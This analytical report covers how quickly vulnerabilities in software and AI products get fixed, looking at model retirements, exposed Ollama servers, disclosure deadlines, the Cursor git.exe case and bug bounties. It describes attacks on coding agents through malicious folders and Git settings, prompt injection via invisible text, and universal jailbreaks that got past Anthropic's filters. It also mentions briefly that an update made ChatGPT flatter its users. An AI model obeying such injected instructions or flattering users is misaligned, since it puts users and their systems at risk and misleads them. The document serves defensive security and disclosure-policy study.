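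*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured how promptly developers switch models when they have no choice. Kim searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. Two people checked a sample of 300 by hand, and Kim used their judgements to correct the totals. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the vendor had shut the old model down. The median change came 158 days after the retirement announcement and 39 days after the shutdown.

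Not every late switch means a product broke. In 45% of the late switches checked by hand, the programmer described a planned change and mentioned no failure, so some of those applications may have been idle. But the search also misses projects that never switched. Retirement is a stronger push than a security notice, since an application stops working if it isn't switched to another model. Customers would probably move even more slowly if the old model had a known weakness but still worked.

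Switching to a new model is usually a small job. Applications that only send prompts needed a median of six new lines of code. The 62 applications that used fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data, needed a median of 693 new lines because the fine-tuning has to be redone on the new model.

### Fine-tuned copies of open-weight models

A fine-tuned copy starts with the base model's parameters, so it can inherit the base model's weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that attack prompts developed on a base model work better on its fine-tuned copies than prompts developed on unrelated models.

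*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small open-weight models. If the developer of one of these models releases a repaired version, each derivative's owner has to repeat their fine-tuning on that version to benefit. Even that may not be enough, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns. The owner therefore has to test the model again after fine-tuning it.

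The developer can't easily warn the owners either. Hugging Face lets people state which model theirs came from, but this is optional and nobody verifies it.

Recalling the copies is even less realistic. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Meta sent copyright takedown requests to unofficial sites that hosted its Llama model, but gave up as the model spread and people contested the requests. Meta was trying to enforce its terms rather than remove a flaw, but a safety recall would run into the same problem.

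*Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a patch that owners can add to a fine-tuned model without retraining it. This would save them much of the work, but they would still have to hear about the patch and choose to use it. One advantage of open weights is that a capable owner can repair a copy without waiting for the original developer.

### Old servers and copied defaults

Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that lets other software send requests to a model on the same computer or over a network. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the public internet for Ollama servers every day for a year, until February 2026. For each of five vulnerabilities, they listed the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again on the last day. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, depending on the vulnerability. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared,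 and at most about 8% of the remaining addresses had upgraded.

A server that upgraded and moved to a new address would count as having disappeared. People who leave a server open to the internet are probably less careful than average, so servers inside company networks may be better maintained.

The overall numbers make operators look much quicker to patch than they were. In the two months after Ollama fixed a flaw that let attackers bypass authentication, the share of servers on older versions fell from 61% to 41%, mainly because new servers with newer versions replaced old ones. For each of the five flaws, at least 882 new addresses also appeared with a version that lacked the fix.

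Some servers are exposed because their owners copied an insecure default. A normal Ollama installation accepts connections only from the same computer. The official version for Docker, a system for distributing ready-to-run software, accepts them from anywhere when started with the standard command, and Ollama has no built-in login. Products built on the Model Context Protocol similarly inherited a default that lets any command run. Changing such a default helps new users, but people who already copied the old settings have to change theirs too.

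AI coding tools can introduce old flaws into new programs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, had ten models write code for 1,000 programming questions and name the library versions it needed. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks with named versions included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's knowledge cutoff. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version limits from an outside source helped substantially.

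Maintainers of AI projects also leave old versions in place. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the public code of 52 open-source language models. About three quarters of the projects that listed their required packages included a vulnerable version. Half of the package updates that maintainers did make came within 11 days of a clean release, but only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any changes related to vulnerabilities.

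### What shortens the gap

Automatic updates spare operators the step of installing a fix themselves, which Ollama's operators rarely took. They suit browsers and coding agents, but a company that has tested its product with one version of a model has good reason not to want that version replaced overnight. Automatic updates can also spread a flaw, as happened when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users. A sensible compromise is for vendors to apply filters and narrow security repairs automatically and let customers choose when to change models.

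More frequent releases help when a finished repair is waiting for the next one. On average, a repair waits half the interval between releases, so Chrome's switch from a six-week to a four-week cycle should cut the average wait from 21 days to 14. An extra release for an urgent flaw avoids most of the wait. Schoen suspects that Chrome is fast partly because of its short cycle and extra security releases. The Pixel cases show that the repair also has to be included in the release.

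Early notice gives dependent projects time to prepare and tells them which of many changes fix security flaws. Only three of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian's agents exploited appeared in Android's security bulletins. Once a repaired kernel was available, fixes for well-publicised flaws reached Pixel phones in a median of 96 days, compared with 161 for the others. The difference is only weak evidence that publicity helps, because it compares three cases with five and leaves out unrepaired flaws. Early notice can also leak, as when Chainguard published PHP's patch early. To give such notice, developers of open-weight models would first need a reliable record of who had built on which model.

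Retirement dates force customers off old models, and longer notice gives them time to move before the shutdown. In Kim's data, 89% of moves from Anthropic's retired models were late, after notices of 60 to 114 days. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, and only 13% of those moves were late. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements, each doubling of the notice was associated with roughly 60% lower odds of a late move. The Assistants API may exaggerate the effect, because replacing it took more than changing a model name, which encouraged customers to plan.

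A firm date seems to matter too. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Customers kept moving off it at a fairly steady rate, with no rush before or after either date.

But a year's notice also lets a flawed model stay in use for another year. For a serious flaw, the vendor should immediately put a filter in front of the old model and use the retirement date to limit how long the filter is needed. Vendors have little reason to fear losing customers over this, since only 8% of the moves with a named destination went to another provider.

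Cloud companies could also help by warning the operators of exposed servers. Ten hosting providers accounted for 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations, so a few companies could reach many operators. Providers could also make their ready-made Ollama installations safer. About 6% of the exposed addresses change every day, so a safer version could spread quickly through new servers, though it wouldn't reach the old ones that people leave running.

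## What disclosure deadlines and publicity do to fix times

Someone who finds a flaw can publish it when they tire of waiting for a fix, or announce a publication date from the start. Either should lead the vendor to fix the flaw sooner, because a flaw harms the vendor more once customers and attackers know about it. Researchers have measured this effect in ordinary software, but for AI products there are only individual cases.

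### Patches before and after publication

Arora and colleagues tested their cost model on 420 software vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003. The same vulnerability often affected several vendors, so the data contain 1,429 vulnerability-vendor pairs. A vendor that had not yet patched a vulnerability was nearly 2.5 times as likely to do so on any given day after publication as before. The researchers estimated that publishing a vulnerability immediately brings the patch forward by about 35 days.

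Comparing average fix times for secret and public flaws can mislead, because flaws that take longer to fix are more likely to become public. Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance each day of fixing a secret flaw and a 2.5% chance of fixing a public one, and a coordinator publishes every flaw still unfixed on day 45. The vendor fixes about 36% of the flaws in secret, after an average of 21 days, and the rest after an average of about 85 days. Publication shortened that second average from about 145 days, but comparing 85 days with 21 would suggest that it slowed the vendor down. Arora and colleagues avoided this mistake by counting each flaw as secret until its publication and as public from then on.

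Other differences are harder to remove. Attacks on a flaw may prompt both the finder to publish and the vendor to hurry, which makes publication look more effective than it is. If a finder publishes because the vendor refuses to act, publication looks less effective than it is. The researchers could allow for a flaw's severity and the type of vendor, but not for how hard the repair was. Since the flaws published early weren't chosen at random, the study is good evidence that publication speeds up patches but weaker evidence of how much.

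Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the data but doesn't settle the matter. In the unadjusted data, published flaws stayed unpatched longer than private ones. The post suggests this was because finders kept severe flaws private and vendors fixed those first. After fitting a Cox regression, it concludes that private flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised version.

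That conclusion doesn't follow from the output as the post describes it. A Cox regression estimates the daily chance of a patch, and the post codes private flaws as 1 and public ones as 0, so a positive result would mean that vendors patched private flaws faster. Either the post's description of the coding or its interpretation of the result is backwards. The model also fits poorly (R² of 0.148, or 0.231 in the revised version), so it neither confirms nor overturns the original estimate.

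### A deadline introduced overnight

Until 4 August 2010, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) set no deadline for vendors to fix the flaws it reported to them. That day, it announced that it would publish any flaw after six months, with or without a patch. McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, compared flaws that ZDI reported in the 87 days after the announcement with flaws it had reported in a similar period about nine months earlier. Vendors had already had the earlier flaws for at least six months when ZDI introduced the deadline, so that group shows what vendors did without one.

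| | Before the deadline | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
| Median time to publication | 190 days | 118 days |
| Took more than six months | 51.8% | 25.9% |
| Published without a patch | 1 (2%) | 12 (15%) |

A difference this large in the share of slow repairs would arise by chance only about once in 800 comparisons. But the study has no control group, so the later flaws may have been easier to repair or been reported to quicker vendors. A drawback of the deadline was that ZDI published twelve flaws that users couldn't patch.

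McQueen and colleagues doubted that shorter deadlines were practical. At the time, CERT/CC allowed vendors 45 days, and Google and the security firm Rapid7 allowed about 60. Of the 473 flaws that ZDI published between November 2009 and April 2011, vendors fixed only about 15% in less than 45 days and 17% in less than 60. But many of these repairs began before ZDI set any deadline, so the figures reflect how long vendors chose to take, and vendors could perhaps have worked faster.

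The same paper includes a small test of publicity's effect on fix times. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest, researchers attack popular products in front of an audience, which embarrasses vendors even though the technical details stay private. Vendors patched five of 15 contest flaws within 45 days and seven within 60, much better than ZDI's usual rate. Five others were still unpatched after at least 310 days. Attention evidently helped with some flaws, though browser makers, who were responsible for most of them, may patch quickly anyway.

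Under ZDI's current 120-day limit, the median repair still takes only slightly less than 120 days. The cost model predicts this, because a vendor that saves money by waiting will finish just before publication.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero has the best-known disclosure deadline. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose when to disclose vulnerabilities. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes during that time took over six months, and some vulnerabilities were never fixed.

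Under the current rules, a vendor has 90 days to make a fix available to users. If it does, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. If it doesn't, Project Zero publishes on day 90. A vendor can get 14 more days if it commits to releasing a fix in that time, but Project Zero still publishes the details by day 120. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Google had made only ten exceptions in about 2,100 cases, and the longest, for the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, lasted 216 days.

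Schoen found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021, down from about 80 days roughly three years earlier. Project Zero's own figures cover February 2015, when the grace period began, to July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team counts both groups as fixed under the deadline, for a total of 96.9%. But that total includes any flaw the vendor would have fixed in time anyway, so it doesn't show how much difference the deadline made.

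Since 29 July 2025 the team has also published a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice includes the vendor, the product and the date the 90 days run out, but no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, says it should increase transparency and help finished repairs reach the products that need them sooner. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, has mixed feelings about the change. One drawback is that a notice without a severity rating gives customers cause to worry without indicating how serious the flaw is.

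The notices make it possible to follow every recent case. The table below combines Google Project Zero's lists for the second half of 2025 (last updated on 17 March 2026) and for 2026 (as of 3 November). It leaves out a duplicate entry and one report that closed without a fix.

| | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed / still open | 37 / 1 | 57 / 50 |
| Average of the fixed reports | 81 days | 48 days |
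| Median of the fixed reports | 75 days | 42 days |
| Median with open reports included | 75 days | about 71 days |
| Google's products that missed deadline and grace | 4 of 7 | 5 of 10 |
| Other vendors' products that did | 1 of 31 | 0 of 35 |

Vendors sped up much less in 2026 than the completed repairs suggest. Those repairs make vendors look almost twice as fast, but nearly half of the 2026 reports are still open, and the quick repairs come in first. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which accounts for the open reports, gives a median repair time of about 71 days. This figure could still move by a week or two, because vendors tend to repair flaws in batches and 14 Apple flaws from late August were waiting together.

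Google, one of the richest technology companies, missed both its own researchers' deadline and the grace period for nine of its 17 flaws, all in Android or Pixel phones. Other vendors missed both for one of 66, though one Samsung flaw was still within its grace period. Android's long release process may explain the difference, or Google's teams may feel less threatened by a deadline from colleagues.

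Some vendors appear to time their fixes to the disclosure deadline. Microsoft's 12 fixes from the 2025 list took between 75 and 103 days, seven of them more than 90. Its usual monthly patch schedule partly explains this timing. In 2026 it fixed two flaws in 8 and 19 days, so a fix close to the deadline isn't always the fastest possible.

These figures can't show whether early notice helps, because it was given for every flaw on the lists. The team looked at different products in 2021 and 2025, so the averages of 52 and 81 days are not directly comparable.

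### Whether deadlines only rearrange the queue

A deadline can speed up the repair of one flaw by delaying others. Suppose a team repairs one flaw a day and has 60 waiting. If a new report with a deadline goes first, the team repairs that flaw on day 1 instead of day 61. The finder sees a repair 60 days sooner, but each of the other 60 repairs happens a day later, so the total wait is the same.

Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. It expects this to stop once more researchers set deadlines and vendors have to invest in faster repair overall. In the example, if every report had a deadline, no report would get priority for having one, and the team would have to repair more than one flaw a day or let some become public.

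There are some signs of improvement. One vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy, which helps finished fixes reach users sooner. Project Zero also compared its reports on another vendor's product over seven years and found that the vendor's response had become 40% faster. Project Zero chose these examples itself and doesn't name either vendor.

A proper test would compare how quickly one vendor fixed flaws reported without a deadline before and after some finders began setting deadlines. If those fixes slowed while fixes for Project Zero's reports sped up, the vendor was only rearranging its work. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, which would require vendors to open their records. The ZDI result and Project Zero's averages show what a deadline does for the finder who sets it, but they are weaker evidence about its effect on users, who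 need every serious flaw fixed.

### The flaw that Cursor left open for seven months

The coding agent Cursor uses Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. On Windows, it looked for Git in several places, including the folder the user had just opened. If that folder contained a program named `git.exe`, Cursor ran it without asking, so an attacker only had to get a developer to open a folder containing a malicious program with that name.

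Mindgard, the security firm that found the flaw, emailed Cursor on 15 December 2025. An automated step at Cursor failed, so Mindgard resubmitted the report a month later through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. The report was rejected the next day as out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw, reopened the report and sent it to Cursor. Cursor then did not answer requests for updates in February, March and April. Mindgard told HackerOne on 1 June that it intended to publish, and it published on 14 July.

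In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor said it had considered the flaw out of scope because customers decide which folders to open. It pointed to Workspace Trust, an optional setting that restricts unfamiliar folders, and called the practical risk limited because the attack needed Windows and a file with a specific name. Cursor also admitted that it should have told Mindgard its decision sooner. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2026-63093*, lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10.

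Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) that Workspace Trust is off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Mindgard has the stronger argument, because developers open unfamiliar code to find out whether they can trust it, and several other Git tools had already fixed the same mistake by looking for Git only in trusted places.

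Cursor eventually did the same, but the date is uncertain. A customer's forum post, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)* (2026), cites press reports in which a spokesperson said Cursor had "addressed" the flaw on 13 July. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also dates the repair to shortly before Mindgard's post. Cursor's own statement didn't mention a fix until August, when the company told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

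If 13 July is right, Cursor took 210 days to fix the flaw and finished one day before publication. The prospect of publicity probably prompted the repair, because that timing is unlikely to be a coincidence after seven months. It isn't public whether HackerOne passed on Mindgard's warning, or whether journalists contacted Cursor first. The repair was a well-known one, so engineering difficulty doesn't explain the delay. Cursor had decided that the flaw was the customer's problem, and it seems to have changed its mind because publication was near.

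Publicity also hurt Cursor directly. The customer on the forum wrote that their company's security team had paused the use of Cursor after the news and couldn't find an official statement that the flaw was fixed. A private report could not have had that effect. Because Cursor fixed the flaw quietly, it also lost some of the benefit of the fix.

Publicity made a difference in the case where an ordinary report had failed, but Cursor fixed comparable flaws without it. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another way for a folder to run commands before the user had approved it. Cursor fixed that flaw in three days, although it then closed the report as merely "informative." Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* reports that the company worked with the security firm Novee to fix a third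 flaw of this type.

### When publication changes little

In September 2026 the firm Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven coding agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains how they work. A folder's Git settings can name a command for Git to run when it checks which files have changed. The agents make that check in the background as they start, so starting one in a folder with a malicious setting runs the attacker's command without asking for approval. An ordinary download through Git leaves these settings out, so the attacker has to send the folder another way, such as in an archive.

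Three vendors had shipped fixes by then, but four of the eight flaws still worked when Manifold retested them on 1 September. One was in Claude Code, where a similar flaw had already come back after being fixed and publicised. Anthropic had changed Claude Code's startup in November 2025 so that it no longer ran this check before the user approved the folder. The security firm Sonar published an account of the flaw in April 2026 and warned that a related problem remained. Manifold then found that a version from 25 June again ran the check before approval. Anthropic fixed that within three version numbers, but a second route was still open in September.

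A company can fix a flaw, see it described in public and still reintroduce it in a later release. An automated test that opens a malicious folder before every release would prevent this. A disclosure deadline wouldn't, because it ends when the first fix ships.

The publicity also didn't stop other companies from making the same mistake. Microsoft fixed the same kind of flaw in its editor Visual Studio Code in 2021, and JetBrains fixed it in its own programming tools soon afterwards, but the makers of seven newer products repeated it.

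paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, notes that Manifold's findings got three points and one comment on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. (The news site has a similar name but is unrelated.) They came out on the same day as major announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI. Publication puts pressure on a vendor only if its customers hear about it, and a small firm can't count on that.

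Publicity has also failed to bring a fix when the vendor disagreed with the finder. When OX Security published its findings about the Model Context Protocol in April 2026, Anthropic kept the design and added a warning to its guidance. Rehberger's posts in August 2025 showed that Google's Jules followed instructions written in invisible text, and Google's Antigravity had the same flaw in November.

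So the AI cases only partly fit the software evidence. Publicity seems to work when the vendor knows how to fix the flaw but has put it off, as with Cursor. It does less when the vendor considers the behaviour correct, or when the flaw comes from a model that many products share. An average effect like the 2.5 that Arora and colleagues found would hide these differences, and applying it to jailbreaks would be a mistake.

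### How long a deadline should be

The case for shorter deadlines is that secrecy protects users less than it used to. A 90-day wait makes sense if the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw, but security researcher Himanshu Anand rejects that assumption and three others in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

Manifold's experience supports Anand. Vendors told the firm that five of its eight reports were duplicates, according to paddo. On the day Manifold published, OpenAI issued three CVE records for the same kind of flaw in its agent Codex and credited three unrelated research groups. An attacker could also find a flaw that several honest researchers have discovered independently.

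The danger of a longer wait depends on how likely attackers are to find a reported flaw before it is fixed. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that an attacker finds it. The chance is then about 9% over 90 days, against 3% over 30. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 1%, those figures become 60% and 26%, and the longer wait goes from a modest risk to a serious one. Nobody has measured the real rate for AI products.

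Attackers can also work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Shehada and Qian's AI agents did this with Android patches, usually in less than a day. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that the time between a patch and a working attack is shrinking.

This speed matters mainly after the vendor releases a patch, because until then an attacker has nothing to work backwards from. Once the patch is out, keeping the details secret for 30 days protects users less, since a capable attacker can reconstruct them in a day while defenders wait. Fast exploitation is therefore a better argument for installing patches quickly than for giving the vendor a shorter deadline, though people often cite it for the latter.

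*Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in July CISA gave US federal agencies three days to deal with a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that attackers were already using. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, quoted by Information Security Buzz, thinks three days is too short for many organisations, which first need automatic ways to apply updates.

One argument for longer deadlines is that many open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, and a deadline doesn't give volunteers more time to write repairs. In the cost model, if a deadline is too short, the vendor misses it and users end up worse off than they would under a longer deadline that the vendor would have met.

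Project Zero's 2026 list suggests how often vendors would miss a shorter deadline. With open reports included, vendors fixed about 21% of the flaws within 30 days and 33% within 45. They had 90 days, so some could surely have gone faster. Three open-source projects, the Linux kernel, the text-drawing library FreeType and the image library libheif, fixed all ten of their flaws in 31 days or less. This suggests that a month is realistic for a well-run project that receives a few good reports, but it is weak evidence about projects that receive hundreds.

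### Anthropic's new 30-day rule

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline for flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. For reports from 1 January 2027, the deadline drops from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. The policy cuts the deadline to seven days if attackers are using the flaw. It doesn't cover flaws that outsiders report in Claude or Anthropic's other products.

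Anthropic's rule is less strict than its deadlines make it seem. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, and maintainers rate far fewer of Anthropic's findings high or critical than Claude does. Anthropic also promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic plans to bring in an outside coordinator and to publish when the deadline passes.

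After a patch is released, Anthropic generally waits 30 days, down from 45, before publishing full technical details. VulnCheck complained that the old policy was contradictory because Anthropic also promised in it to share details as soon as a patch was available. The new policy contains both commitments too. They are compatible if Anthropic publishes an outline first and the full details later, but the policy could be clearer about this.

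The pace of reporting matters more here than the length of the deadline. Thirty days may be enough for each flaw if Anthropic sends a project ten of them at a rate the maintainers can handle. If it sends all ten on one day, a 30-day deadline requires ten repairs in a month, and a 90-day deadline would give the maintainers three times as long. A finder with an AI tool can report flaws faster than anyone can repair them, so a fair deadline has to depend on how many reports the finder has already sent. Anthropic's rule comes closest to this of those published, but it leaves the pace to negotiation.

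One finder's long deadline doesn't bind anyone else who finds the same flaw. As more people run similar tools, the first to publish effectively sets the deadline for all of them, which is another reason for the Linux kernel and curl to handle many reports in the open.

### Who should know before there is a fix

A finder can take a middle course between secrecy and full publication by warning some people early. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives about 50 large organisations access to a model that is good at finding flaws. At first, these partners had to keep their findings to themselves. In May 2026 Anthropic let them share the findings with other security teams, regulators, maintainers and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Congressman Josh Gottheimer had written to the company that no contract should stop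 anyone from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). Critics also argued that secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

Project Zero normally refuses to share reports with affected third parties, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about who gets included. Instead, its early notice gives everyone only a product's name and a date. That is fairer and hard to abuse, but it isn't enough information for a company to protect itself. Sharing reports works better when the recipients can do something useful before the patch arrives, such as switching off a feature. Knowing to block programs in project folders, for example, would have helped Cursor's customers for months.

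Publishing the full details of an unfixed flaw is riskier for AI products than for the software that Google Project Zero studies. Project Zero argues that its reports hardly help attackers, because a typical one describes only part of a working attack and a skilled attacker would need to build the rest. It adds that opportunists prefer design mistakes that take little extra work to exploit. Many flaws in coding agents are of that kind. For example, anyone can rename a program to `git.exe`, and a published prompt may work as soon as someone copies it.

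The team also says that a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline, which would keep the dangerous period short. This no longer holds for Google's own products. On 3 November, five flaws in them were 42 to 141 days past deadline.

Some weaknesses can't be fully repaired by anyone, such as prompt injection in an assistant that reads email, so waiting 90 days for a fix makes no more sense than waiting 30. A finder could instead set a date by which the vendor must limit the damage, for example by stopping the assistant from loading outside images. The finder could then publish what the assistant can do and how customers can protect themselves, but hold back the exact prompt. This keeps most of the pressure on the vendor, because customers can see the risk, and gives attackers less help. A jailbreak that helps people harm outsiders needs even more caution, because the outsiders can't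 protect themselves by changing a setting.

If a vendor says it won't fix something, Project Zero's rule is to stop treating the report as a vulnerability and publish it straight away with the team's own assessment. The team says that vendors have judged its reports more carefully as a result. If Mindgard had followed this rule and Cursor had stood by its first answer, customers would have learned about the flaw in January instead of July. The rule especially suits AI vendors because they often reject reports as expected behaviour, and a vendor that is confident in its design has little reason to object when people discuss it.

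## What bug bounties buy

Unlike a disclosure deadline, which puts pressure on the vendor, a bug bounty pays the person who finds the flaw. This could lead outsiders to find more flaws or write better reports, and it might get flaws fixed sooner. Researchers have good evidence that bounties turn up flaws, but less evidence about their effect on report quality and hardly any about their effect on repair times. Nearly all the data come from ordinary software.

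### What the money finds

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 on Firefox. The reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Staff might have found some of these flaws anyway, so the bounties probably added somewhat less than these shares. Each programme cost about as much as one developer on a browser security team, according to Network Computing.

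Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* made a similar comparison using public programmes on HackerOne in the winter of 2018–19. The average programme paid $83,950 a year for 156 valid reports, 13 of them critical. Hiring another software engineer in London would have cost about $65,000 in the first year.

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) points out that this figure leaves out platform fees and the time staff spend checking reports. That time can cost more than the rewards. Suppose 15% of submissions are valid and each submission takes two hours to check. To get 156 valid reports, the company must check 1,040 submissions, which takes one engineer a full working year. If only 5% are valid, it takes three engineers that year.

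A count of flaws also doesn't show how much danger the bounty removed. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, argues that a report's value depends partly on whether attackers would have found the flaw before the vendor's own staff did. Reporting a severe flaw that nobody else would have found for ten years may be worth less than reporting a moderate one that anyone with a scanner can find.

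### How hunters respond to time and price

Most programmes get a burst of reports at the start. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that the rate of discoveries fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is weeks since launch. At that rate, a programme with 20 discoveries in its first week would get about five in week 32 and four in week 52.

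Bringing in new hunters helps a programme find more bugs, because each hunter tends to run out of ideas. In these data, a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. A hunter's expected payoff at the tenth find in one programme was about a third of the payoff at the first. Hunters did better by moving between programmes, and established programmes received fewer reports in months when new ones opened.

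Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect from new programmes in a larger dataset of over 50,000 valid reports to public and private programmes between 2014 and 2020. Unlike the earlier study, their method accounts for the possibility that companies start bounties because existing ones are doing well. But their estimate is imprecise, so new programmes may still draw some hunters away. They agree that reports decline as a programme ages. Walshe and Simpson describe a fairly constant rate after the first burst, which may be the same pattern, since a 1/*t*^0.4 curve falls by only 24% between weeks 32 and 64.

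Higher rewards bring in few extra reports. Sridhar and Ng estimate a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, which means doubling the reward increases the number of valid reports by about 7% to 15%. For Walshe and Simpson's average programme, that would be 11 to 23 more reports a year. Because the company would also pay double for the 156 reports it already gets each year, each extra report would cost roughly $4,700 to $8,600. With the total extra money, the company could instead hire at least one more engineer to repair flaws.

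The true elasticity is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't account for severity. HackerOne's managers also told them that the best hunters care more about how much a bounty pays than beginners do. HackerOne employs Ng, supplied the data, and benefits if small companies believe they can run a bounty program cheaply.

### Whether vendors fix flaws faster

None of these studies compares repair times with and without a bounty. Walshe and Simpson come closest to measuring a vendor's speed. HackerOne asks organisations to answer a report within five days and triage it within ten, and on average they met this standard in 97% of responses. That is a good record, but only for the first steps. Sridhar and Ng report a median of 52 days to resolve a report but have no comparison group. The browser study is also inconclusive. Mozilla had the older bounty, yet its patch times for critical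 flaws varied widely, according to Softpedia.

Sridhar and Ng found no clear link between a company's past repair times and the number of valid reports it received. In theory, hunters should prefer vendors that fix flaws quickly, because the longer a flaw stays open, the more likely it is that a second hunter will find it and get no bounty. If hunters do avoid slow vendors, the effect is too small or too variable to show up in these data.

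Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, could provide a better test. The project lost its bounty in 2026 because an outside fund stopped paying for it, not because of its repair record. The project said its response times and release process would stay the same. Researchers could compare its repair times before and after the change, though they would have to allow for the rise in AI-assisted reports over the same period.

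### What AI companies pay for

The largest AI companies offer their top rewards for different things. In March 2025, OpenAI raised the maximum in its security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, from $20,000 to $100,000. That October, Google opened a separate programme for AI flaws, with a top reward of $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. Microsoft's maximum for flaws in Copilot was also $30,000. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions.

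Vendors are less consistent about how quickly they promise to respond. Piao and colleagues found a response timeline in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of those that don't. Some vendors promise an answer within 90 days, and others only as soon as possible. Ten of the 264 vendors run private programmes, in which only invited hunters can see what is in scope.

Anthropic's jailbreak bounties provide the most detailed results. In 2024, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of its filters, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public in February 2025. In that test, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak,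 and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. That comes to about $15 per hour, and most participants got nothing, which fits the finding that many bounty hunters don't work mainly for money.

After Anthropic redesigned the filters to check questions and answers together, paid testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random about once every 3,700 hours, as in the public test, the testers would still have had a 63% chance of finding none in that time.

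The bounties clearly influenced the repairs, probably because Anthropic was paying people to attack a system it was already trying to improve. The published results don't include how many days each repair took, and they leave unclear whether a bounty would help with a flaw that no team wants to take responsibility for.

### How a bounty can hide or delay a repair

A bounty can delay a repair by removing the threat of publication. Many programmes restrict what hunters may publish, and a hunter who breaks the rules can lose the reward. In the cost model's worked example, a vendor facing publication on day 90 finishes the repair that day. If the hunter instead accepts a reward and promises to stay silent until there is a fix, the vendor doesn't finish until day 120. The delay saves the vendor $2,500 and costs its customers another $30,000. The vendor could avoid the delay by paying the hunter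 and still allowing publication after 90 days.

Secrecy is easier to justify when publishing a working jailbreak could help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for universal jailbreaks on biology questions required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. But OpenAI could still publish the number of jailbreaks found and the date it blocked each one, which would let outsiders judge its speed without helping attackers. If a vendor publishes nothing about a report it paid for, outsiders can't tell whether the payment led to a repair.

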